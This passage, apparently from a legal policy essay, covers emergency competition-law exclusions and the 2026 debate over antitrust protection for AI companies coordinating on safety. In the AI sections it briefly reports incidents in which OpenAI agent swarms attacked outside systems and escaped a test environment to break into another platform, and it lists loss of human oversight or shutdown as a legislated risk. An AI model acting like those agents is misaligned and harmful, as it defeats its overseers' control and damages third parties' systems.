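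The agencies appear to have issued neither replacement guidelines nor a business review letter on AI safety by the end of November 2026. AI companies have wanted guidance since at least June 2023, when Anthropic asked regulators to clarify what safety coordination the antitrust laws permit. The agencies may be waiting to hear from the companies. In September 2026, a senior American official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible collaborations on AI safety before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. A request for a business review letter would give the agencies a specific plan to judge.

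## Orders that lift competition law for a whole sector

Britain's supermarkets began sharing stock figures on 6 March 2020, as panic buying emptied their shelves, and on 10 April they formally reported what they had agreed. An exclusion order, which temporarily removes a category of agreements from competition law, protected them throughout. It came into force on 28 March and was backdated to 1 March. The supermarkets did not have to apply for it, because a minister decided which kinds of agreement the emergency justified and the order covered any firm whose agreement fitted the description.

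### Britain's groceries order

Chapter I of the *Competition Act 1998* prohibits much the same agreements in Britain as Article 101 does in the EU. The Secretary of State can make an order excluding an agreement, or every agreement of a particular description, from this prohibition for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". The order can also provide that the prohibition never applied to those agreements, which legalises what firms have already done. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces the Act, does not have to approve the order.

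Ministers had made only four orders under this power in the previous 20 years, on subjects such as warships and weapons, according to *A summary of the government's response to date, 14 May 2020* (2020), a briefing by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. In 2020 they made six because of the pandemic.

The government announced the groceries order on 19 March, after supermarkets had asked what they could lawfully do together, according to the law firm Bristows' *The UK government's temporary relaxation of competition law for grocers*. A junior minister signed the order at 1 pm on 27 March, the government laid it before Parliament at 2.30 pm, and it took effect the next day. By convention, such orders take effect at least 21 days after they are laid. The government cited urgency as its reason for not waiting and for holding no formal consultation, according to the Department for Business, Energy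 and Industrial Strategy's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusion)* (2020).

Parliament could annul an order of this kind but did not have to approve it first, which is a weak check on a short-lived permission. Opponents of a later order, for dairy produce, put down a motion to stop it. The UK Parliament's *Competition Act 1998 (Dairy Produce) (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020* (2020) records that the motion lapsed at the end of the parliamentary session in April 2021, almost nine months after the order had expired.

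Retailers and their suppliers could make agreements on eight subjects under *The Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020* (2020). They could:

- limit how much of a product each customer bought;
- share staff and premises;
- narrow the range of goods they supplied;
- exchange daily stock figures;
- exchange information about hauliers and warehouses;
- help vulnerable customers and critical workers;
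- close shops or change their opening hours;
- supply areas at particular risk of shortage.

Hauliers and warehouse operators had a separate, shorter list of permitted agreements. Neither group could share information about costs or prices. Each agreement had to be intended to prevent or reduce disruption caused by the coronavirus and could not restrict competition in any other way.

A firm that met these terms had immunity because the prohibition did not apply to its agreement, but no official confirmed that it had met them. In court, a British supermarket therefore had to show that its conduct fitted the order's wording, whereas an Australian one could produce a decision that named it. The order also gave no exemption from Article 101, the EU prohibition, which still applied in Britain until the end of 2020.

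South Africa's trade minister acted faster, issuing a block exemption for health care on 19 March 2020, four days after the government declared a national disaster. Exemptions for banks, shopping-centre landlords and hotels followed within days. Like the British orders, these exemptions covered whole categories of agreement. But the health care exemption applied only when hospitals and medical suppliers cooperated at the health department's request, whereas British grocers could act on their own initiative. The hospitals and suppliers also could not discuss prices unless a minister authorised it.

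### What the firms had to report

Firms kept their immunity under the groceries order only if they notified the Secretary of State in writing within 14 days. They had to state who had made the agreement, what it was, when they had made it and which groceries it concerned. They did not have to give evidence that the agreement was necessary, and the Secretary of State did not have to reply. For agreements made before the order, the 14 days ran from 28 March.

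Suppose two chains agreed on 4 May to sell each customer no more than three packets of pasta. If they told the minister by 18 May, the agreement counted as permitted from its first day. If they missed that deadline by even two days, none of it was protected, however sensible the limit was.

Asda's *Notification under Article 8 of the Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Coronavirus)* (2020) lists four agreements from before the order. Eleven chains had exchanged information on stocks and shortages in talks hosted by a trade association and the environment department, Defra. Six had arranged help for vulnerable customers, partly by matching a government list against their own customer records. Five had coordinated limits on purchases of items such as toilet rolls, rice and pasta, and had also coordinated their opening hours. The limits began on 10 March, 18 days before the order took effect.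 Ministers knew about much of this, and the Prime Minister had joined some of the calls, but before the order the chains were relying on the government's goodwill.

Asda also warned that it was sometimes hard to tell where one agreement ended and the next began, or when the chains had made each one. This matters when a deadline runs from the date of the agreement. In Tesco's *Notification under Article 8 of the Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Coronavirus)* (2020), four chains reported joint help for isolated customers in Northern Ireland. They had been discussing it with officials since 6 April, and they put it into effect from 13 May and reported it on 26 May. The notice was in time if the agreement dated from 13 May, as Tesco seems to have assumed, but late if it dated from the talks in April. Nobody was likely to sue over food deliveries to isolated people, but firms whose customers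 were more likely to object would want a clearer starting date.

The government published the notices in a register, *Competition law exclusion orders relating to coronavirus (COVID-19)*, which first appeared on 21 May, almost eight weeks after the groceries order took effect. The grocery entries are numbered up to 18, but this is not a reliable count of the agreements, because Asda put four into one notice and Tesco had reported some of the same arrangements separately.

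### How the orders ended

The groceries order at first had no expiry date. The minister was to end it by publishing a notice, at least 28 days ahead, once the threat to supplies had passed. A parliamentary committee that checks such orders found the same clause in the orders for Welsh health services and dairy produce, and doubted whether the Act gave the minister this power. In response, the government removed the clause from the orders still in force, so that ministers would need a further order to end each one, according to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Competition Act 1998 (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusions)* (2020).

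The groceries order ended on 8 October 2020, when the contracts to supply food to people shielding from the virus also ended. In December the government made another in case grocery supplies were disrupted again, according to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Public Policy Exclusion)* (2020). That order expired on 31 March 2021. The orders for health services and for ferries to the Isle of Wight lasted until 29 July 2021, 16 months after the first of them.

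Ministers therefore withdrew every permission, though not always quickly. A fixed expiry date is better because competition law applies again even if the minister forgets to withdraw the permission, and a government that wants more time has to justify it in a new order.

### Permission to supply less

Most emergency approvals in 2020 aimed to get more goods to people who needed them. The groceries order was a partial exception because it let supermarkets agree to limit purchases, for example to two packs of toilet roll per customer, and to shorten opening hours. Shorter hours reduce service, but purchase limits mostly spread the same stock among more customers. The dairy order went further and let rivals agree to produce less.

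When restaurants and cafés closed, demand for milk fell by about 2 million litres a day, from a British output of more than 40 million. Fresh milk does not keep, and cows produce most in spring, when the factories that make cheese and milk powder are already busy. Farmers faced having to pour milk away. On 17 April the government announced that it would relax competition law, and on 2 May *The Competition Act 1998 (Dairy Produce) (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020* (2020) took effect, backdated to 1 April.

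Farmers, processors and milk traders could now coordinate a "temporary reduction of milk production", but only to avoid dumping surplus milk or to limit the environmental damage from dumping it. They could not aim to push any supplier out of the market, and they could not share information on costs or prices. They had the usual 14 days to report. The order expired after three months unless the minister ended it sooner.

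These limits do not remove the main problem with an output restraint. If processors and farmers agree to produce 5 per cent less milk, less is wasted, but the price is also higher than it would otherwise have been. Spot prices, which buyers pay for milk outside long-term contracts, had fallen in April to their lowest since at least 2014, so the industry had good reason to welcome both effects. The order addressed this problem through a test based on the agreement's purpose, which outsiders would find hard to check even though the parties could easily state it in a notice.

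Nobody reported a joint cut. The register contains only two dairy notices, both from Dairy UK, the processors' trade association, and both describe surveys. In its first notice, Dairy UK (2020) said it had refused to start its survey without legal clearance. Defra gave that clearance by email on 21 April, telling the association to treat the changes as already in effect although they were "not yet law". The association then asked processors how much milk they expected to throw away and how much spare capacity they had.

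One employee handled the replies. Dairy UK gave its members only combined, anonymous figures, except that it told firms expecting to discard milk which companies had spare capacity, but not how much. This is very close to the go-between arrangement that the European Commission considered safe, and it might not have needed an exclusion order.

The survey found no general problem. The 32 companies that replied handled about 11.3 billion of the 14.5 billion litres of milk in Britain's annual total. Only a tiny fraction expected to discard any milk, and the others had ample spare capacity. About 40 per cent had measures that reduced production. Some had asked their farmers to produce less. Others already paid a lower price for part of each farmer's milk, and that price fell automatically with the market. Each buyer could take these measures with its own farmers, without consulting a competitor.

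By the third survey, no company expected to discard milk. On 29 May, less than four weeks after the order took effect, Dairy UK (2020) told the government that it could withdraw the order, but the order remained in force until 1 August.

The dairy order is therefore good evidence that a government will legalise a joint cut in output, but it does not show how such a cut would have worked. Farmers may have had little interest in one. The Agriculture and Horticulture Development Board, an industry body, estimated that a farmer would lose more than 18 pence for every litre not produced, even after savings on costs. Under a voluntary plan, each farmer would do best if the others cut their output and he did not.

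The European Union gave farmers a similar freedom for longer. On 30 April 2020, the day the British minister signed the dairy order, the Commission adopted three regulations under the EU's crisis rules for agriculture. Farmers and their organisations could jointly plan how much milk to produce. Potato growers and growers of flowers and other plants could also plan production and withdraw crops from sale. Each permission lasted six months. Three weeks earlier, the Commission had warned other industries not to use the crisis to limit production at consumers' expense. The farming rules, by contrast, apply when a market is severely out of balance, so a glut alone can justify using them.

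Supervision was light. Groups reported their agreements to national authorities, and the Commission said it would watch consumer prices. The reports did not go into a single public register like the British one, so it is harder to tell how much growers used the permissions. In both systems, the goods to be held back were ones that customers had stopped buying, which would not be true of a delayed AI model.

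### Carbon dioxide and fuel in 2021

Britain again used its power to lift competition law when high natural gas prices led CF Fertilisers, the main British supplier of commercial carbon dioxide, to stop production in September 2021. Food processors, hospitals and nuclear plants use carbon dioxide. The government paid the company to keep operating for three weeks and told it to find a commercial solution with its three distributors in that time.

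To do this, they had to discuss volumes and customers, as well as costs and prices, which the groceries and dairy orders had barred firms from sharing. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Competition Act 1998 (Carbon Dioxide) (Public Policy Exclusion)* (2021) explains that the order excused these talks for a two-week negotiation period. The order also let the distributors coordinate deliveries if supplies failed again. Any contract from the talks had to end by 31 January 2022, when the order expired.

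The companies did use this order. CF Fertilisers notified the government of new contracts with Air Liquide, BOC and Nippon Gases, and said it had negotiated with each separately. It had signed the Air Liquide contract on 11 October, five weeks before the order came into force on 15 November. Until then, the two companies were relying on a minister's announcement that an order was coming.

| Order | Took effect | Earliest conduct covered | Days covered before it took effect | Ended |
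| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groceries | 28 March 2020 | 1 March 2020 | 27 | 8 October 2020 |
| Dairy produce | 2 May 2020 | 1 April 2020 | 31 | 1 August 2020 |
| Carbon dioxide (joint deliveries) | 15 November 2021 | 30 September 2021 | 46 | 31 January 2022 |

Backdating an order lets firms act on the first day of a crisis, but only if they trust the minister to sign it. An announcement does not bind a court, so if the minister resigned or decided against the order before signing it, the firms would have admitted to an agreement with competitors and would have no defence.

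In late September 2021, a shortage of lorry drivers led to panic buying at British petrol stations. The business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, met the industry on 26 September and announced that oil companies could share information to improve supply, as the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain suspends competition law for fuel sector* (2021) reported. He activated the Downstream Oil Protocol, an agreement between the government and the fuel companies about distributing fuel in a shortage. He did not suspend the whole Competition Act, despite the headlines. An exclusion order of 2012 already covered such protocols, so the government needed no new legislation, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Panic at the pumps*.

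This was the fastest of the British procedures and arguably the safest. Officials had chosen the firms and the kind of cooperation years earlier, without time pressure, and the exclusion applied only while the protocol was active. The procedure works for emergencies that a government can foresee in some detail.

The government has also used these orders outside emergencies of this sort. In October 2021, an order on football broadcasting rights let the Premier League renew its television contracts without a new auction. The phrase "exceptional and compelling" evidently gives ministers considerable discretion. The last order in the pandemic series, for English health services, expired on 31 March 2022, and ministers seem to have made no others in 2023 or 2024. The nearest recent counterpart is Australia's class exemption of 2026.

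### Whether emergency contact breeds collusion

Peter Ormosi and Andreas Stephan warned in *The dangers of allowing greater coordination between competitors during the COVID-19 crisis* (2020) that lawful contact could make unlawful collusion easier later. A cartel is hard to set up because its members have to find terms that suit them all, trust one another and notice when somebody cheats. Managers who have spent six months agreeing on purchase limits and opening hours have practised finding terms and trusting one another, and they keep that experience and their contacts after the order expires.

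Even if competitors are banned from discussing prices, they can share other information that weakens price competition. A supermarket that learns each morning that its rival is nearly out of pasta, for example, knows it need not cut its own price that week. Similarly, the summary that Dairy UK and the development board sent to Defra on 27 April 2020, which Dairy UK then shared with its members, included several forecasts of falling milk prices. These came from market indices and outside analysts, not from the members' own price lists, so there is no reason to think that anyone broke the rules. But processors buy milk from farmers, and a common forecast could make it easier for them all to lower what they pay.

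In its memorandum on the groceries order, Britain's Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy acknowledged that firms might learn how their competitors operate, but wrote that a breakdown in food supplies would be much worse. It did not carry out a full impact assessment because it expected the order to last less than a year.

Speed is a weaker argument for exclusion orders than it looks. Britain took nine days from announcing the groceries order to bringing it into force, while Australia's supermarkets had an individual authorisation one business day after they applied. An exclusion order saves time when hundreds of firms need permission at once, because none has to wait its turn.

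A village shop could use the groceries order without paying a lawyer to draft an application, so supporters of such orders can also argue that they treat small firms fairly. In practice, large retailers and wholesalers sent in the notices, as the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy acknowledged when it ended the order. The order also did not require the big chains to open their agreements to other firms, a condition the European drug makers had to meet. A small shop could cooperate with other small shops but could not insist on seeing the stock figures that 11 large chains were exchanging.

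There is little evidence of lasting harm. When the CMA examined rising food prices in 2023, it concluded that weak competition between grocery retailers was not driving them. That is mildly reassuring about the supermarkets, which had cooperated more than any other group on the register except perhaps the hospitals. But the CMA was not studying the order, and prices were rising so fast for other reasons that it could easily have missed a small effect from the supermarkets' earlier contact.

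## The AI companies' request for an antitrust waiver

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for an antitrust waiver so that rival AI developers could hold certain conversations about safety. Six days later, subscribers sued Anthropic and three of its competitors, alleging that the companies had already agreed to slow down. British supermarkets had started cooperating before they had legal protection, but a minister could backdate an order to protect them, which no American official can do.

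### What the companies already share

The largest AI developers exchange safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, threats from people trying to misuse them, and capabilities that cause concern.

Even so, members avoided discussing how to counter distillation, according to testimony by the Forum's director, Chris Meserole. Distilling a model requires sending it a huge number of questions. Developers can look for accounts that behave unlike ordinary customers, but if an outsider spreads its questions over three developers and several hundred accounts, each developer sees only part of the pattern and may not recognise it. The three would probably find the accounts sooner if they shared what they saw.

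The three rivals would take a greater legal risk if they next agreed to cut off the same customer. The customer could call this a group boycott, which is sometimes illegal per se. A customer that distils models is probably building a competing one, so it would have a motive to sue and a business loss to claim. The 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats might not protect the developers, because Congress wrote it with attacks on computer systems in mind, and a distiller may be a paying customer that only asks questions. Members also had little hope of official reassurance while the Justice Department's review-letter process was dormant.

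### Six days in September

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, gave two reasons for slowing the rate at which AI models improve. First, AI systems had begun to help build their successors, which was speeding up progress across the industry. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

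Amodei wanted every leading developer to give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, and he committed Anthropic to doing so at once. He also wanted developers in democratic countries to coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Governments would separately try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. The coordination between developers raised antitrust problems, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of it were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to an Associated Press report summarised by So (2026) in *Chatbot subscribers accuse AI giants of antitrust law breach*.

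Under current law, no official can simply grant such a waiver. Agency letters do not bind private plaintiffs, and the section 708 defence covers only agreements that the government initiates.

A waiver for conversations would also leave out the most consequential part of Amodei's plan, an agreement on the rate of progress, unless its wording went well beyond conversations. The Sherman Act forbids agreements rather than conversations, but plaintiffs can use conversations between rivals as evidence of an agreement if the rivals all slow down afterwards. A waiver might prevent that use.

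Amodei argued that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which explains why he was not content for each company to slow down alone. The argument is awkward in antitrust terms, because under competition a firm is supposed to lose customers when it improves its products more slowly than its rivals.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said the same day that his company would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported Amodei's call to slow down. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, wrote that Amodei could seek a waiver in the United States but Europe "has nobody to ask". This slightly overstates the difference, since companies can still ask the European Commission for a guidance letter.

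Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI had no plans to hold off until Congress passed a law or the companies got an exemption. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) describes this as work on AI safety.

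### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September, four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, the plaintiffs live in Florida and California and pay for the chatbots Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

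The subscribers allege that the four companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) points out that the subscribers' evidence consists of executives' public statements and press reports. They have no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the response to it as an acceptance, and describe the deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They argue that most of the coordination took place on 12 September, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

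The subscribers also cite the waiver request as evidence. They argue that Amodei's request shows the companies understood the legal risk of coordinating, and that Altman's refusal to wait shows they went ahead intentionally. They also say that no waiver exists, that Congress has passed no exemption, and that no agency has compelled the companies to act. If no agency did, the companies cannot claim the immunity for federally compelled cooperation that helped the medical distributors in 2020.

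Lehane's statement does not fit this account perfectly. If the companies had been working together for several weeks by 15 September, they began before Amodei asked for a waiver, so the work cannot have started as a response to his essay. This timing slightly weakens the claim that the essay was an offer the other companies accepted, but it also means that they were talking before any of them had publicly asked for legal protection. The content of the talks matters more than their timing. If the companies only compared safety tests, the talks were probably lawful, but if they discussed when to train or release models, the subscribers have a much stronger case.

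The plaintiffs claim that a joint slowdown harms them by reducing the value of their subscriptions. They sued six days after the essay, so most of any loss still lay in the future. They seek treble damages and an injunction, and for the injunction they have to show only a threatened loss. To prove damages, they would have to estimate how good the chatbots would have become without the alleged agreement. This would be difficult in an industry where, as Amodei wrote, progress "will still seem fast" even after a slowdown.

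The subscribers limited their claim in ways that make it harder to dismiss as an attack on safety. They object to what they call a "shortcut", in which the companies replaced "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". They support any company that decides independently to slow down, and they do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption, which American law generally lets competitors do together. They also do not allege that the companies' fears are fake. They would gain little by doing so, since the engineers' case of 1978 already makes it hard to defend a restraint on competition as a safety measure.

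The court may have to decide early on whether the complaint describes an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that competitors do not violate section 1 merely by acting alike, so plaintiffs must allege facts suggesting that the competitors agreed to do so. The companies could argue that executives who publicly endorse a policy have not promised their rivals anything. Amodei's essay set no dates and no maximum rate of progress, so the parties to such an agreement would have little to carry out. The subscribers could answer that Lehane confirmed private contacts as well as public support.

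The evaluators could help either side. Amodei called them the key to verifying any commitments on pace. Cartels also need to check whether their members are cheating, so the subscribers could argue that the evaluators police the deal. The companies could cite Felstead's point that an independent auditor strengthens the case for the rule of reason.

The four companies did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked them for comment on 19 September. By early December, no outlet appears to have reported an answer to the complaint or a ruling. This is not surprising, because federal rules give defendants 21 days to respond after being served, or 60 days if they waive formal service, and the parties often agree on longer.

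In November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofit groups sued several of the same companies in a California state court over incidents in which AI agents had escaped human control. The defendants were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with an incident in July, when hundreds of agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment and broke into another company's platform, and OpenAI did not discover it until days later. The nonprofits' demands do not contradict the subscribers', because a company could take more care on its own without giving the subscribers cause to complain, but it would bear the commercial cost of the delay alone.

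### Acting before clearance

The subscribers do not object to a company that asks for an exemption and waits for it. A company that asks and then goes ahead without one is in a worse position than if it had never asked, because its request shows that it saw the problem. Dairy UK avoided this in 2020 by waiting for clearance before it surveyed its members, though it had to wait only a few days.

If American companies start cooperating before they have approval, neither a business review letter nor a later finding under section 708 protects them from private claims over what they have already done. An Australian authorisation can now sometimes provide that protection.

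Official encouragement counted in firms' favour under the European framework of 2020, but it does not give American firms antitrust immunity. The White House has since issued an Accord on Super Intelligence that, according to Amodei, advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. A company that follows this advice is still acting voluntarily, so if it also agreed with its rivals to slow down, it could not claim that the accord compelled it to.

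The suit could also discourage openness. The companies' executives argued for a slowdown in public, where customers, officials and journalists could criticise the idea, and the plaintiffs used those statements to build their case. A cautious lawyer might now advise the executives to say less. That would be a bad outcome because outsiders cannot check private coordination, which would also look much worse than public statements if a court later ordered the companies to hand over their emails.

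### The arguments over a waiver

FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned the companies' sincerity. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, he is wary because they ask Washington for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree on limits themselves. The two requests overlap, since companies need no exemption for a pause that the law requires. But they are compatible, because Congress may take years to pass a law, and someone who expects a serious danger within 6 to 12 months could reasonably ask for temporary permission to coordinate in the meantime. Ferguson's doubts matter because the FTC is one of the two agencies that would have to write any guidance.

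Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration has accused the companies of "moat-digging", meaning that they want to protect their position against competitors. The exemption goes much further than the narrow waiver for safety conversations in Amodei's essay, so officials with that concern had more reason to worry about it.

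In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He explains that a slowdown might suit Anthropic, because a leader has much to gain if its closest rivals agree not to overtake it. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race, had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

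But a voluntary slowdown would be a poor way for the leaders to protect their position, because it would give everyone else time to catch up. Meta, for example, is a defendant in the nonprofits' suit but not in *Buist*, and nobody has alleged that it joined the slowdown. The charge would be more convincing if the companies also obtained rules that slowed their smaller competitors. The leaders may also fear one another more than they fear the companies behind them, in which case they would gain from slowing down together even if it didn't protect them from those companies.

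Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao also oppose an exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), they call the request "a ruse", but they propose a way to structure safety talks among AI companies until Washington has what they consider real leadership.

Most of the antitrust experts on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel preferred agency guidance to a formal exemption, but their reasons varied. One thought developers had already shown that they lacked the right incentives, and wanted the government to regulate AI in advance. Another suggested that a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety within existing law. Several feared that Congress would write a single rule for very different situations, or one that new technology would soon make obsolete, whereas agencies can easily amend or withdraw guidance. One panelist, however, wanted an exemption or guidance for any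 explicit coordination, to avoid a "slippery slope".

The agencies can easily change their guidance, which is a drawback for companies that must rely on it, as they learned when the agencies withdrew the collaboration guidelines in 2024. Guidance also would not have prevented *Buist*, because it does not bind subscribers. The panel's preferred remedy therefore suits companies that want to know what the agencies think about shared safety tests, but it does much less for companies that want to slow down together, which is what the Chamber had asked about.

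Some lawyers think the companies already have most of the freedom they need. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that existing routes to coordination offer different degrees of protection and oversight, and leave more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Felstead takes a similar view. They are probably right about shared tests and incident reports, which make up much of what developers could usefully do together. The case for new legal protection rests mainly on joint limits on development or release, which its opponents also have the most reason to distrust.

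### Amodei's proposals in November

By November, Amodei was putting more weight on legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described the coordination he had proposed in September as governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI. He outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. The principles do not include an antitrust waiver. If Congress set the speed limits, companies could obey them without a waiver, though they might still want protection for talks about how to implement the limits.

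Anthropic also acted alone, delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The *Buist* plaintiffs say they support such independent decisions. Anthropic needed no one's permission for the delay, but it did not oblige rivals to do the same.

Some members of Congress have instead tried to make joint action lawful. In September, Gold (2026) reported one such attempt in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. A bill from Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks would protect companies that notify the government of their plans, without making them wait for approval.

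## The 2026 US bill that would replace approval with notice

On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill that would let rival AI developers delay a dangerous model together without anyone's approval. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced it in the House the same day. The companies would only have to send the Justice Department written notice before the delay began. In the engineers' case of 1978, the Supreme Court left it to Congress to decide whether safety can justify limits on competition, and the sponsors want Congress to accept that justification for certain dangers from AI.

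The U.S. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105 in the Senate, H.R. 9914 in the House) contains a notice procedure that would protect firms once they have told the authority what they will do, without waiting for a decision. It would also protect companies that share information about the same dangers, even if they notify no one.

### Six covered risks

Companies could use the bill only against a "covered artificial intelligence security risk". This means the potential for AI to do any of six things:

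1. give China, Russia, North Korea or Iran a model that significantly threatens US national security, whether they steal it, distil it or develop it themselves;
2. substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
3. disrupt critical infrastructure, or make its operators lose control of it, with a likely significant impact on security or public health;
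4. substantially reduce the ability of developers, users, evaluators or public authorities to oversee the AI, contain it or shut it down;
5. improve AI autonomously in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the harms above;
6. be vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of those harms, or that benefits one of the four countries.

A model that could help someone build a biological weapon clearly qualifies, even if nobody is known to be trying to build one. Fraud, bias, lost jobs and most factual errors by chatbots do not qualify.

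The bill's language on autonomous improvement is the part most relevant to the slowdown that Amodei called for seven weeks later. If companies could identify a specific risk involving autonomous improvement, they could try to use the bill for an agreement on the rate of AI progress. Such an agreement would go much further than the waiver for safety conversations that Amodei requested.

### Sharing information and agreeing to wait

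The bill's first protection covers two or more "non-Federal entities", such as developers, evaluators and cloud companies, that give each other information or assistance about a covered risk. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff. The entities could work through a body such as the Frontier Model Forum, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026).

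The second protection covers output restraints. Companies could agree to delay or otherwise limit the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI, as long as they gave notice first.

Both protections require companies to act for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, but the bill defines "exclusive" so that other purposes may account for an insubstantial part of what the companies do. A company that receives information must also use it only for security, and must have reasonable internal controls to keep it from, say, the sales department. A developer that hoped to respond to an emergency within hours would therefore need to set up those controls in advance.

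Distillation shows how the two protections fit together. According to a one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could easily reach. Under the first protection, several developers could pool their records to find such accounts, and each could then decide which ones to close.

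If the developers agreed to close the same accounts, they would probably need the second protection, because the first does not permit boycotts. They could describe the closures as a limit on the "use" of AI and notify the Justice Department. So companies responding to the sponsors' favourite example of a threat may have to give notice as soon as they do more than compare records.

Just Security gives other examples of useful joint limits. The government has asked developers, by executive order, to let it review new models for 30 days before release. Several companies might be willing to allow more time, but each could fear losing customers if it did so alone. They might also agree to offer new models only to trusted partners at first, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model. One company's caution achieves little if its rivals release models of similar strength to everyone, because a Chinese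 lab could distil those instead.

### After the companies send their notice

The notice goes to the Assistant Attorney General who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. It must detail the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. The bill sets no waiting period, so the companies could begin as soon as they had sent the notice. The Department would not have to reply, and its silence would not count as approval.

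Companies must give notice before they carry out the delay, but apparently not before they agree on it. This makes sense in an emergency, since they cannot describe a restriction until they have settled its terms. But companies that discuss a delay and decide against it would never send a notice, so if someone later sued over the talks, the companies would have to defend them as information sharing.

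The Department would have to keep notices confidential, even when someone requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, the federal law on access to government records. This would prevent a notice from revealing a dangerous capability before anyone had fixed it. It would also keep customers and excluded competitors from learning about the restriction unless the companies announced it.

The Department could use a notice only to decide whether to seek an injunction and to pursue one. This reassures companies that prosecutors will not use the notice to build a criminal case, but the rule may be too strict. If three developers reported a model that could help build a biological weapon, the report would go to antitrust lawyers, who could probably consult biological weapons experts about a possible injunction. It is unclear whether the lawyers could pass on the warning for any other reason.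 The companies could warn the right officials themselves, but the bill does not require them to.

The Attorney General could ask a court to stop the companies if they cannot prove their good faith and exclusive purpose. Even if they can, the Attorney General could ask the court to stop them by showing that their conduct is "reasonably likely" to increase the covered risks overall.

Suppose three American developers postpone their next models for six months because the models are too good at breaking into computer systems. The Attorney General might argue that the greater danger is a Chinese developer catching up during the delay. A judge would have to compare the two risks, and the bill contains no method for comparing them. If the Attorney General won, the companies would have to end the delay, but they would keep their defence against damages for the months they had already waited.

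Customers could still sue, and the companies would have to raise the bill's protection as an affirmative defence. They would have to prove that, more likely than not, they acted in good faith and solely to reduce the risk. Under section 708, a firm can show the court a plan that the government wrote, but under the bill the companies' main document would be their own notice.

Their executives' statements could make the defence harder. A plaintiff's lawyer would quote Amodei's remark about not sacrificing commercial advantage as evidence of a second, commercial purpose. The companies could answer that they delayed for safety, and coordinated only because waiting alone would have put any one of them at too great a commercial disadvantage. That is a good answer, but they would have to persuade a court of it after they had already coordinated.

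The defence would cover federal antitrust law and state antitrust laws that do not conflict with it. As under section 708, plaintiffs could try to get around the defence by suing under state consumer protection laws.

### Weak points in the drafting

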